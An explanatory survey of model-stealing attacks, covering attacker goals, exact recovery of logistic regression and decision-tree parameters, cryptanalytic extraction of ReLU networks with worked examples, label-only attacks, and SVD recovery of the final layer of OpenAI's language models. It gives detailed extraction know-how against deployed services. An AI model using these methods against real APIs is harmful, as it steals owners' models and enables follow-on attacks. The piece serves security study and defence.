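# Model stealing and parameter extraction attacks: what attackers are after and what stolen parameters reveal

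## What it means to steal a model, and what attackers want from it

Model stealing, also known as model extraction, means obtaining a machine-learning model's parameters, or a working copy of its behaviour, without the owner's permission. The target model is the one the attacker wants to copy or learn about, and the copy is what the attacker ends up with, whether exact or approximate. The subject dates from about 2005, when Lowd and Meek showed how to work out the weights of a simple two-class classifier by changing its inputs a little at a time and watching for the point where its answer flipped. Most of the research dates from 2016 or later, according to Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber's 2023 survey of more than 100 papers, *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*.

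### What there is to steal

A model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and computes an output through a fixed series of arithmetic steps. During training, a program compares the model's outputs with the desired answers on a large set of examples and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the parameters until the outputs are close to those answers. The architecture specifies how many layers the model has, how wide they are and which operations they perform. In the simplest kind of neural network, a layer takes a list of numbers a, multiplies it by a matrix of weights A, adds a list of constants B and applies a fixed non-linear function g, so its output is g(Aa + B). A common choice for g is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

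The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. A language model works the same way, and its possible answers are the words and word fragments in its vocabulary that could come next in the text.

Owners who want to keep a model to themselves run it on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets users send inputs and receive answers without seeing inside the model. A query is one input together with its answer. Services differ in how much detail their answers include. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), whose terms most later work uses, distinguishes five levels: the top label alone, the label with a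 confidence score, the scores of the k most likely labels, the scores of all labels, and the raw logits. An attacker generally gets further with more detail.

A trained model is worth copying because much of its cost comes before the final training run. The developer has to collect data, pay people to label it, and try architectures and settings that fail. Jagielski and colleagues cite a Google model of 340 million parameters, small by present standards, that needed $61,000 of hardware for each training run. They add that the search for a good design often costs more than training the final model. A thief skips that search. The owner's legal position is also fragile. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the law protects models as trade secrets, and a leak can end that protection.

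### Three routes to a model

In the most studied kind of attack, the attacker queries the model and either solves for its parameters from the answers or, far more often, trains a new model on those answers. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it is an ordinary, legitimate technique when the owner of the first model agrees to it.

Attackers can also extract a model by measuring the hardware that runs it. A chip's power use, electromagnetic emissions and processing time all vary with the numbers it is processing, so these side channels can reveal information that the API never returns. In 2019, Batina and colleagues recovered the weights of neural networks by monitoring the power use of a microprocessor while it ran them. The method worked on networks of more or less any depth, and Jagielski and colleagues considered it the only practical direct extraction up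 to the time they wrote. These attacks require access to the machine, or at least to one that shares resources with it.

Finally, an attacker can steal the file that stores the parameters. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2026 review of threats to self-driving cars, counts unauthorised access to model files as model extraction, alongside queries and side channels. Most of the academic literature leaves file theft out. Oliynyk and colleagues explain in their 2023 survey that someone with white-box access already knows the architecture and parameters, so has no reason to steal the model. That is sensible for a study of algorithms, but it excludes the one route where the attacker doesn't have to infer anything about the model.

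### Four degrees of copying

Jagielski and colleagues order attacks by how closely the copy has to match the target model. Here, O is the target model, Ô is the copy and x is an input.

- Task accuracy is the easiest goal. The attacker wants Ô(x) to be the right answer as often as possible on the task's ordinary inputs. What O would have said does not matter.
- Fidelity is the probability that Ô(x) and O(x) agree, right or wrong, over some chosen distribution of inputs. The choice matters: a copy can have high fidelity on ordinary photographs and low fidelity on doctored ones.
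- Functional equivalence requires Ô(x) = O(x) for every possible input.
- Exact extraction requires the same architecture and the same parameters, number for number.

Nobody can reach the last of these from a ReLU network's answers alone. If you double every weight and constant that feeds into one unit and halve the weights that carry its output onward, the network's behaviour stays the same, because ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z). Swapping two units within a layer, along with their connections, changes nothing either. Every network therefore belongs to a large family of networks with different parameters and identical behaviour, and queries can at best identify the family. That is enough for an attacker who only wants to run the copy. Simpler models lack these symmetries, and Oliynyk and colleagues report attacks that solve for the parameters of a logistic regression exactly, using one to four queries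 per parameter.

No functional-equivalence attack can work efficiently on every network, which is why these attacks always start from assumptions about the target. Jagielski's team showed this by constructing a two-layer network of width 3k that gives a non-zero output on only a tiny part of its input space. Finding that part takes on the order of p^k queries, where p is the number of values an input feature can take. For 8-bit pixels p is 256, so a network only 30 units wide (k = 10) requires about 10^24 queries. Ordinary trained networks need not resemble this construction.

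The 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues divides attackers' goals into two main categories: stealing a model's exact properties and approximating its behaviour. The exact properties are learned parameters, architecture, and training hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the strength of regularisation). Approximating behaviour can mean matching the target's level of performance or matching its individual predictions. To evaluate a stolen property, one measures how far it is from the true value, and to evaluate copied behaviour, one counts the answers that are correct or that match the target's. The categories overlap, since an attacker who recovers all the parameters also gets the behaviour.

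### How accuracy and fidelity come apart

Suppose a target model and its copy each answer 900 of 1,000 yes/no test inputs correctly. Both have 90% accuracy, but their fidelity, the share of inputs on which they agree, can be anywhere from 80% to 100%. If the copy makes the same 100 mistakes as the target, they agree on every input and fidelity is 100%. If the copy's 100 mistakes are all on different inputs from the target's, they disagree on 200 inputs and fidelity is 80%. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both are wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Two wrong answers to a yes/no question are the same answer, so expected fidelity is 82%.

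*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) gives the formula for agreement by chance, p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' accuracies. The paper corrects for chance by subtracting this value from the observed agreement and dividing the result by one minus the same value. In the example, a fidelity of 95% becomes (0.95 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.72. A fidelity of 82% becomes zero and is not evidence of a successful theft, because two equally accurate models with independent errors would agree that often by chance.

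Real models seldom match this baseline of independence, though. Geirhos and colleagues found that image classifiers with quite different architectures tend to fail on the same pictures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with one third for random picks. The overlap was greater for more accurate models. High agreement between two strong models is therefore weak evidence that either is a copy of the other.

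Jagielski and colleagues tested whether an attacker can reach high fidelity just by training on the target's answers. They repeatedly trained models on the same labelled data from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, varying only the parameters' starting values and the order of the examples. The models were about 90% accurate and agreed on 93.4% of test pictures. When the starting values and order were also fixed, leaving tiny irregularities in the graphics chip's arithmetic as the only source of randomness, agreement rose to just 93.7%. Agreement was much lower on unusual inputs, at 67.1% on pictures altered to cause errors and 60.2% on random noise.

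The 2020 paper concludes that even someone with the target's own training set could not exceed roughly 93.4% agreement with the target, and *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) repeats the figure as the maximum reached. This limit does not apply to every model. In the same 2020 paper, copies of a classifier for photographed house numbers matched their target on 97.61% of test images after 4,000 queries. The cause of the mismatch does apply more generally, because training involves chance events that the target's answers do not reveal, and their effects show most on unusual inputs.

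How closely a copy must match its target depends on the attacker's motive. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) separates theft from reconnaissance. A thief, in this sense, wants to stop paying for the API and would welcome a copy that corrects the target's mistakes. For this purpose, 250 queries were enough to copy the house-number classifier, producing a model with 95.82% accuracy against the target's 97.36%. The attacker in that experiment already had the target's training images and lacked only their labels, an advantage few real attackers would have. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants the copy to reproduce the target's mistakes as well, because they plan to attack the original next.

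### When the copy is only a step

The best-studied use of a copy for reconnaissance is to prepare adversarial examples, inputs with small alterations that cause a model to answer wrongly. These are much easier to construct with the model's parameters, so the attacker builds them against the copy and then sends them to the original. Papernot and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this. Researchers measure success by transferability, the share of inputs that fool both the copy and the original. Published scores are hard to compare because larger alterations transfer more easily whatever the quality of the copy, and papers set different limits on their size. Among twelve papers that report transferability, Oliynyk and colleagues found maximum alterations ranging from 0.01 to 0.9 on the papers' own scales.

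A copy can also help an attacker learn about the training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record, such as one patient's scan, was used in training. A common clue is that models are more confident about examples they were trained on, so a copy that reproduces the target's confidence gives an attacker some of the same information. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) identifies model inversion, which reconstructs training examples, as another attack a copy can support. Neither attack always requires a stolen model. For example, attackers can run membership inference directly through an API that returns probabilities.

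Impersonation is less clearly a reason to steal a model. A copy that sounds like a famous model can pass for it, but so can any cheap model that a reseller sells under that name.

| Goal | Access needed | What is obtained | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | Labels or scores from an API, plus suitable inputs | A substitute that does the same job | House-number classifier copied with 250 queries (Jagielski and colleagues) |
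| Fidelity | The same, on the inputs that matter to the attacker | A copy that repeats the target's mistakes | The same classifier, 97.61% agreement after 4,000 queries |
| Functional equivalence | High-precision logits and freely chosen queries | A network with identical behaviour, though its numbers may differ | Two-layer ReLU networks |
| Exact parameters | Scores and a known architecture for simple models; the file for large ones | The actual numbers | Logistic regression |
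| One component | Log-probabilities, or a setting that shifts the logits | One layer's weights | Last layer of OpenAI production models, for under $20 (Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*) |
| Attack on the original | A copy with similar errors | Inputs that fool the target | Adversarial examples built on a copy |
| Knowledge of training data | Probabilities from an API, or a copy's parameters | Evidence that a record was used in training | Membership inference |
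| Impersonation | Control over what customers receive; a copy is optional | Trust or payment due to another model | A reseller serving a cheaper model |

### Other ways to sort the attacks

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, sort attacks by mechanism rather than by goal. Their classes are query-based, data-driven, side-channel and gradient-based attacks, plus a fifth for attacks on text, vision and graph models. They justify the order by the channel through which information escapes, from the most explicit to the least. This suits a defender who has to decide which channel to close. But the fifth class doesn't fit this scheme because it is defined by the kind of data rather than the channel, so an attack on a language model through its API belongs in two classes.

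The same team uses a different scheme for language models. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the extraction of functionality, of training data and of prompts, the instructions that a developer places before the user's text. Parameter recovery is classed under functionality. Training data is included because it is the source of everything the model has learned. This stretches the word "model" a good deal, because an attacker who obtains a memorised email address or a hidden prompt has valuable text but no model to run. Zhou and colleagues have a neater scheme, based on whose secret has leaked. They place weights and hidden prompts under the confidentiality of models and applications, and training data under the confidentiality of users and data. *JudgeStealer* (2026) uses a narrower scheme with only two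 classes for language models, functionality and components, which is close to the distinction in Oliynyk's 2023 survey.

Sorting attacks by goal clarifies what counts as success and which defences help. A copy with 90% accuracy and 82% fidelity serves someone who wants to avoid fees well, but it is nearly useless to someone who needs the target's particular errors. Similarly, a provider that stops returning log-probabilities makes it much harder to recover a layer but does little to hinder training on the text of the answers.

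The drawback is that goals are hard to observe. A provider sees queries, and the same queries can serve several goals. Goals can be unclear even in published attacks. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that only a small fraction stated a threat model explicitly. They had to infer the rest from the experiments, using the measure each paper reported to identify the goal. The theft of a weight file fits the scheme worst, since whoever has the file can pursue every goal in the table without having chosen one beforehand.

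## Recovering exact parameters, from logistic regression to ReLU networks

A logistic regression turns a list x of d numbers into one probability p, and an attacker can recover its parameters with school algebra. The model multiplies each number by a weight, adds the products and a constant b (the bias), and puts the total through the function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. So p = σ(w·x + b), where w is the list of weights. Taking the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), undoes σ and leaves w·x + b, so each query gives the attacker a linear equation in d + 1 unknowns. This means d + 1 queries are enough if none of the equations follows from the others. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues pointed out in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that this attack applied to every cloud prediction service they considered.

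A logistic regression model with two inputs, weights (2, −1) and bias 0.5 returns 0.622 for the input (0, 0). The log-odds of this output equal the bias, 0.5. The input (1, 0) returns 0.924, with log-odds of 2.5, so the first weight is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. The input (0, 1) returns 0.378, with log-odds of −0.5, so the second weight is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. These three queries recover all three parameters to within 0.01, even with the outputs rounded to three decimals.

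If the service rounds its answers to one decimal, the same inputs return 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, and the algebra gives weights of about 1.79 and −0.81 and a bias of 0.41. These parameters are clearly wrong, but the copy is still quite a good classifier because its dividing line, x₂ = 2.21x₁ + 0.5, lies close to the original's, x₂ = 2x₁ + 0.5.

An attacker can recover the precision lost to rounding by making more queries. The rounded answer changes from 0.6 to 0.7 where the true probability is 0.65, which is a log-odds of 0.619. An attacker who holds x₂ at zero and keeps halving the interval in which the change occurs will find it at x₁ ≈ 0.0595. This gives the equation 0.0595w₁ + b = 0.619, which further queries can make as accurate as the attacker wants. A service that returns only a label has a single threshold, at a probability of 0.5, where the log-odds are zero. Searching for it gives equations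 of the form w·x + b = 0, which determine the weights only up to a common factor. Lowd and Meek's 2005 attack works this way.

In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, equation solving took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than one part in a billion. Lowd and Meek's label-only search needed about 2,050 queries on average for the same models. The number of queries depends on how many inputs the model has, not on how much training data its owner collected, so a model that was expensive to train can take as few queries to copy as any other.

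With more than two classes, each of the c classes has its own weights and bias, making c(d + 1) parameters. The 2016 attack fits these numerically, using about one query per parameter. For softmax models, fewer queries would be enough. The logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities is again linear in the input, so the attack needs only d + 1 precise answers. These would reveal only the differences between the classes' weights, since adding the same numbers to every class's weights changes no probability. On these models, rounding the probabilities to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did much better than training on labels alone.

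The team then attacked two commercial services, using models they had trained in their own accounts. On Amazon, copying a handwritten-digit classifier with 64 inputs and ten classes took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost 7 cents. Copying a model trained on census data took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds, and cost 15 cents, because Amazon's default settings sort numerical inputs into bins before the regression and the attacker first had to find the bin edges. Both copies matched their targets on every input tested.

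### Decision trees

BigML, the other service, sold access to decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input (such as whether the size is above 40) and ends at a leaf, which holds a label and a confidence score. Equation solving doesn't work on decision trees because their output doesn't vary smoothly with the input. But the scores often differ from leaf to leaf, and BigML returned them to five decimals, so an attacker can use the score to identify the leaf.

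The attacker starts from any input, say a red object of size 50, and records its score. They then vary only the size, using binary search to find where the score changes. If it changes at 40 and 60, the path to this leaf must require a size between 40 and 60. Trying each colour in turn shows which colours lead to the same leaf. Each new score marks an unexplored leaf, and the attacker repeats the procedure from the input that produced it until no new scores appear.

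BigML also accepted inputs with missing values, which made extraction easier. If a tree tests a missing value, it stops at that node and returns the score stored there. An attacker can therefore start with an empty input and fill in one value at a time. At first, only the value tested at the top node changes the score, so the attacker can identify that test and then work down the tree. For a tree trained on tax records, this reduced the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609. The top-down attack also worked better when leaves shared scores. A tree built from a survey on how people like their steak had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct scores. The leaf-by-leaf attack's copy matched this tree on 92% of test inputs. The top-down attack's copy matched it on all of them, and took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. Extracting a smaller tree for credit decisions took 1,150 queries and ten and a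 half minutes, most of it spent waiting for BigML to respond.

### Why bends reveal weights

Neural networks are harder to extract than logistic regression because the equations are no longer linear, and a numerical solver can settle on wrong parameters that approximately fit the model's answers. When Tramèr and colleagues treated a network with 20 hidden units as a system of equations, they needed 11,125 queries for its 2,225 parameters and reached 99.96% agreement with the original on test inputs.

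ReLU networks have a weakness that allows a more exact method. Each neuron is off when its input is negative and on when its input is positive. As long as no neuron switches, the whole network computes one linear function. The function bends where a neuron's input crosses zero, so the network's output is a surface of flat pieces joined at bends, each caused by one neuron.

A small network shows how much a bend gives away:

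f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) + 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 5)

The attacker can query f but doesn't know the numbers in it.

1. *Find a bend.* Along the line x₂ = 0, the output is 10 at x₁ = 0, with a slope of 2, and 15 at x₁ = 1, with a slope of 8. Each slope takes one extra query close by. Two straight lines with these slopes meet at x₁ = 0.5, at a height of 11. A query there returns 11, which confirms that the interval contains one bend and locates it. Had the answer been different, there would have been several bends, and the attacker would have split the interval.

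2. *Compare slopes on the two sides.* At the bend, the slope in the x₁ direction jumps by 6, which is the neuron's outgoing weight 3 times its first incoming weight 2. In the x₂ direction the jump is 3, which is 3 times the size of the second weight. The other neuron is on throughout, so its contribution cancels. The incoming weights are therefore in the ratio 2 to 1, ignoring signs. Moving along both directions at once gives a jump of 3. It would have been 9 if the weights had the same sign, so the signs are opposite and the weights are proportional to (2, −1). Since the neuron's input is zero at (0.5, 0), the bias on the same scale is −1.

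3. *Settle the sign.* The neuron could still be ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) or ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂ + 1), which bend in the same place. Because ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), the two differ only by a linear function, and nothing measured at this one bend shows whether that linear part comes from this neuron or from the others. The attacker has to find a direction that changes this neuron's input and no other's. Here that is (1, −1), which leaves x₁ + x₂ unchanged. From the bend, a step to (0.6, −0.1) raises the output from 11 to 11.9, and a step to (0.4, 0.1) leaves it at 11. The neuron is on in the first direction, so its weights are (2, −1) and not (−2, 1).

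4. *Peel off the layer.* After doing this for every neuron, the attacker can compute the first layer's output for any input. What is left of the network is one layer shorter. In this case it is linear, and ordinary equation solving finishes the job.

The procedure cannot determine the scale of each neuron's weights or the order of the neurons, because of the symmetries described in the previous section. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) adds two more changes that leave the network's output the same: merging two neurons that have identical incoming weights and biases, and deleting a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. Scaling a neuron's weights by a negative number does change the output, because ReLU treats positive and negative inputs differently, so step 3 is unavoidable.

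Jagielski and colleagues were the first to make the method work in practice on networks with one hidden layer using ordinary queries. Milli and colleagues had earlier proposed a version that assumed an API that returns slopes directly. For a digit classifier with 12,500 parameters, the attack used about 150,000 queries, and the copy gave the same label on all 10,000 test images. At 100,000 parameters it took 1.2 million queries, and the copy differed on about two images in 10,000. The errors arose because roughly one slope measurement in 10,000 was wrong. A single wrong weight makes the neuron's bias wrong too, and that affects every answer. In the worst case, agreement fell to 80%. Jagielski and colleagues raised it to 99.75% by keeping the recovered first-layer weights and using ordinary training to correct the biases and fit the second layer. This also extended the attack to 400,000 parameters,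 with 99.31% agreement.

### Deeper networks

In a network with several hidden layers, an attacker who finds a bend doesn't know which layer it comes from, and can't freely set the inputs of a deeper neuron because they are the outputs of other neurons. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, solved both problems by treating the network as a cipher and its parameters as the secret key. The attacker chooses inputs and studies how small differences between them spread through the layers, which codebreakers call a differential chosen-plaintext attack. Neural network designers aim for accuracy, not the resistance to such attacks that cipher designers have spent decades developing.

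To sort bends by layer, the attack collects many of them and applies the slope comparison to each as if it came from the first layer. Two bends from the same first-layer neuron give the same weights up to scale. Bends from a deeper neuron give different weights at different places, because the earlier layers change what reaches that neuron. Weights that turn up repeatedly therefore belong to first-layer neurons, and the attacker sets the rest aside for now.

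For the next layer, the attacker moves the input in random directions, computes how the known first layer responds, and solves a system of equations for the weights. Typically about half of the first-layer neurons are off at any given input, and the attacker can't recover the weights attached to them there, so one measurement gives only part of a second-layer neuron's weights. Two partial results for the same neuron usually overlap, so the attacker can rescale one to match the other and join them.

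Rounding errors grow from layer to layer. In the 2020 experiments, errors were around one in a million in the first layer and one in ten thousand in the second, which can be enough to make the third unrecoverable. To correct them, the team used the rough copy to predict where each bend should be, queried the target to find where it actually was, and solved again for the weights. This typically reduced relative errors from 2^−15 to 2^−35.

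With these refinements, Carlini and colleagues extracted a digit classifier with one hidden layer and 100,480 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most 2^−25 (about 3 × 10^−8) on any input. The attack used more than twice as many queries as Jagielski's team had used for a network of that size, but its copy was far more precise. The deeper networks they extracted were much smaller. One with two hidden layers and 4,020 parameters took 370,000 queries, and one with three hidden layers and 1,110 parameters took 230,000.

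They stayed small because the signs were hard to recover. Step 3 above requires a direction that changes one neuron's input and no other's. An attacker can find one only by controlling the inputs to all the neurons in the layer independently, which most practical networks don't allow. The fallback was to try every combination of signs in a layer. A layer of 20 neurons has about a million combinations, and a layer of 256 has 2^256, or roughly 10^77.

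Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced the exhaustive search with a statistical test called the neuron wiggle. At a bend, the attacker shifts the input slightly in the direction that changes the chosen neuron's input much more than the other neurons' inputs. This shift affects the output through the chosen neuron only on the side where that neuron is active. The attacker therefore compares the output changes in the two opposite directions and takes the direction with the larger change as the active side. A single comparison can be wrong because the other neurons' inputs also change a little, so the team repeated it at 200 bends per neuron. Two faster algebraic methods handle the first two hidden layers and the last one.

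They tested this on an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and 1.25 million parameters. Using the wiggle alone, they got 10 of the 2,048 signs wrong, all among the low-confidence results that the method checks again. It took about four minutes per neuron, and they estimated half an hour for the whole network on a 256-core computer. The method remained accurate even though the attacker had little control over the deeper layers. From the fourth layer onwards, small changes to the input could move a layer's 256 values in only about 68 independent directions.

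The team recovered only the signs in this experiment, though people often cite it as the extraction of a million-parameter network in 30 minutes, a reading the paper's abstract invites. For the sizes of the weights, they relied on the 2020 method. *Navigating the Deep*, a 2025 paper on that step, reports that in practice the method works only on very shallow networks. It identifies several causes, offers a fix for each, and claims the first end-to-end extraction that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size rather than exponentially. If that is right, the 2023 result solved the part of the problem that had looked hopeless, but recovering the sizes of the weights was further from solved than most readers assumed.

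### When the API returns only a label

The ReLU attacks described so far all measure slopes, so they need numerical outputs. An attacker who sees only labels can still find the boundary where one label changes to another, and in a ReLU network this boundary also consists of flat pieces. Suppose the small network above answers "yes" when f is above 14 and "no" otherwise. The boundary follows the line x₁ + x₂ = 2 as far as the point (1, 1), where it turns onto the line 8x₁ − x₂ = 7. At that corner 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 = 0, so the corner lies exactly on the first neuron's bend. By tracing boundaries and measuring their corners, an attacker can collect much the same geometric information as before, but with more queries. The attacker can't recover the overall scale of the output, because doubling both f and the threshold changes no label.

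*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presents the first attack that in theory achieves functional equivalence from labels alone. The attack took several hours on a single processor core for a network of 100,000 parameters. The number of queries grows polynomially, but the computing time grows exponentially. A few weeks later, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) claimed polynomial growth for both and reported extracting nearly a million parameters from an image classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers. Eight months after that, *Navigating the Deep* claimed the first end-to-end method for the easier case in which the attacker sees numerical outputs. The two claims are hard to reconcile, though the papers may mean different things by "end-to-end".

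*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) also challenges the label-only claim, focusing on neurons that are on for almost every input. An attacker who sees numerical outputs can mostly ignore these neurons, because a neuron that never switches off acts as a linear function that can be absorbed into the next layer. With labels only, a single such neuron can stop the attack, and leaving it out causes errors too large to neglect. The attacker could look for an input that switches the neuron off, but this becomes exponentially harder with depth, so the attack does not always run in polynomial time. The paper proposes recovering the missing parameters indirectly, from their effects on deeper layers.

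How often this matters depends on how common such neurons are. Canales-Martínez and colleagues saw always-on neurons only in untrained networks, though they did find always-off neurons in trained ones. They studied one family of networks, which is too little evidence to conclude that the problem is rare.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Network | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | Probabilities | Logistic regression, ten classes, 650 parameters | 650 queries, 70 seconds |
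| Jagielski and colleagues | Logits | One hidden layer, 100,000 parameters | 1.2 million queries |
| Carlini and colleagues | One numerical output | One hidden layer, 100,480 parameters | 3 million queries, under an hour |
| Carlini and colleagues | One numerical output | Three hidden layers, 1,110 parameters | 230,000 queries |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | Logits or probabilities | Eight hidden layers, 1.25 million parameters, signs only | About 30 minutes on 256 cores (estimate) |
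| *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* | Label | 100,000 parameters | Several hours on one core |
| *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* | Label | Four hidden layers, nearly a million parameters | Polynomial queries and time |

### How far the method reaches

Numerical precision is the most immediate limit. To measure a slope, the attacker divides a small change in the output by a small change in the input. If the API rounds its output to three decimals and the input moves by 0.01, the slope can be off by as much as 0.1. A larger step would reduce the error but might cross another neuron's bend and spoil the measurement. The published attacks that use numerical outputs assume 64-bit arithmetic, which carries about 16 significant digits. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledged that their attack failed when the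 API returned less information, such as altered probabilities or only the label. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found 64 bits sufficient for eight layers but expected much deeper networks to need more, and an attacker can't get more digits than the service computes. Label-only attacks avoid this limit because they need precise inputs rather than precise outputs.

The attacker also has to know when to stop. Jagielski and colleagues proved that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard in general, even for someone who has the weights of both, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Blum and Rivest showed in 1993 that deciding whether any choice of weights fits a fixed set of inputs and outputs is NP-complete, even for a network with three neurons. Extraction attacks probably avoid this second obstacle because the attacker chooses the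 inputs, but it would apply to someone who had only recorded other customers' traffic.

The use of ReLU is the only assumption that Carlini and colleagues called fundamental, though the method extends to any function made of straight segments. One example is leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor instead of setting them to zero. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid have no sharp bends for the attack to find, but that doesn't make smooth networks safe in principle. Fefferman proved in 1994 that the complete input-output behaviour of a sigmoid network determines its architecture and weights, apart from trivial symmetries. However, his theorem assumes perfect knowledge of that behaviour, which no finite number of queries can supply. More recent work has tried to move beyond ReLU, including papers on "non-linear" and "various" activation functions cited in *Breaking TraintoDefend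 via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026).

Researchers are also trying to relax the other assumptions. The 2020 attack requires knowing the architecture in advance, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) aims to remove that requirement. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) has the same aim for convolutional networks, which apply one small set of weights across a whole image. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) uses the fact that real classifiers return a score for every class rather than a single number. For the label-only case, *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) takes an algebraic approach, and *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) concentrates on recovering signs.

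Exact parameter recovery is still far from working on large language models, partly because of their size. The 2020 attack used about 30 queries per parameter on its largest network, and at that rate a model with 100 billion parameters would take 3 trillion queries. That estimate assumes the method would work on transformers, the architecture behind these models, which Canales-Martínez and colleagues list among their open problems. A transformer's attention mechanism multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so its output doesn't consist of flat pieces, and the activation functions are usually smooth. Their analysis also excludes skip connections, which every standard transformer uses to carry a layer's input past that layer.

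Text poses a further difficulty because every attack on ReLU networks described here depends on changing an input by a tiny amount. With text, the attacker can only replace one word with another, which changes thousands of internal values at once, so the slopes that these attacks rely on are not defined. The last layer of a transformer is an exception because it multiplies the internal values by a single matrix to produce the logits, and linear algebra can recover much of that matrix without measuring slopes.

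## Recovering the last layer of OpenAI's language models

A language model's last layer takes a list of a few thousand numbers, the hidden vector h, and multiplies it by a matrix W. This gives one score, called a logit, for each token (a word or word fragment) in the model's vocabulary. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered W from two of OpenAI's models for under $20, up to an ambiguity explained below. According to the paper, nobody had extracted precise information about a deployed transformer before.

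### Why two outputs can determine all the others

The attack works because W is a tall matrix. It has one row per token and one column per number in the hidden vector, and vocabularies are much larger than hidden vectors. LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but a width (the length of its hidden vector) of only 4,096. Each prompt therefore produces 32,000 logits that depend on 4,096 numbers.

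A model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two might have a matrix W with rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). A hidden vector (h₁, h₂) then gives the logits h₁, h₂, h₁ + h₂ and 2h₁ − h₂. One prompt produces the hidden vector (1, 2) and the logits (1, 2, 3, 0). Another produces the hidden vector (3, 1) and the logits (3, 1, 4, 5).

An attacker who has only these two outputs doesn't know W or the hidden vectors, but can work out every output the model can produce. Any hidden vector is a mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1), and multiplying by W preserves the proportions, so every output is a mixture of the two known outputs. Suppose a third prompt gives 0 and 1 as its first two logits. If the mixture contains a times the first output and b times the second, then a + 3b = 0 and 2a + b = 1, so a = 0.6 and b = −0.2. The attacker can then calculate the other two logits without seeing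 them, since they must be 0.6 × 3 − 0.2 × 4 = 1 and 0.6 × 0 − 0.2 × 5 = −1. The full output is (0, 1, 1, −1).

All the outputs of this model lie on a plane inside a four-dimensional space. The outputs of LLaMA 7B lie in a 4,096-dimensional subspace of a 32,000-dimensional space. This limitation restricts the probabilities a model can express, and researchers knew it as the softmax bottleneck years before anyone used it for an attack.

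### Reading the width and the matrix

With a real model, the attacker doesn't know in advance how many outputs are enough, so they collect outputs for many prompts, put them side by side in a matrix and apply singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD finds the independent directions in which the outputs vary and gives each direction a singular value, which measures how much the outputs vary along it. For the three outputs above, the singular values are about 7.6, 3.2 and 0. Two are non-zero, so the width is two.

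Because computers round numbers, the singular values of real outputs never quite fall to zero. An error of 0.01 in the last logit of the third output would raise the third singular value to about 0.004. The attacker therefore looks for the largest ratio between neighbouring values, which here is clearly the drop from 3.2 to 0.004.

Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models whose widths they knew. Five of the measurements were exact or off by one, including 8,192 for LLaMA 65B. The sixth was 757 for GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, because the model's hidden vectors vary in only 757 directions at ordinary precision. The other 11 directions appear at higher precision, with very small singular values.

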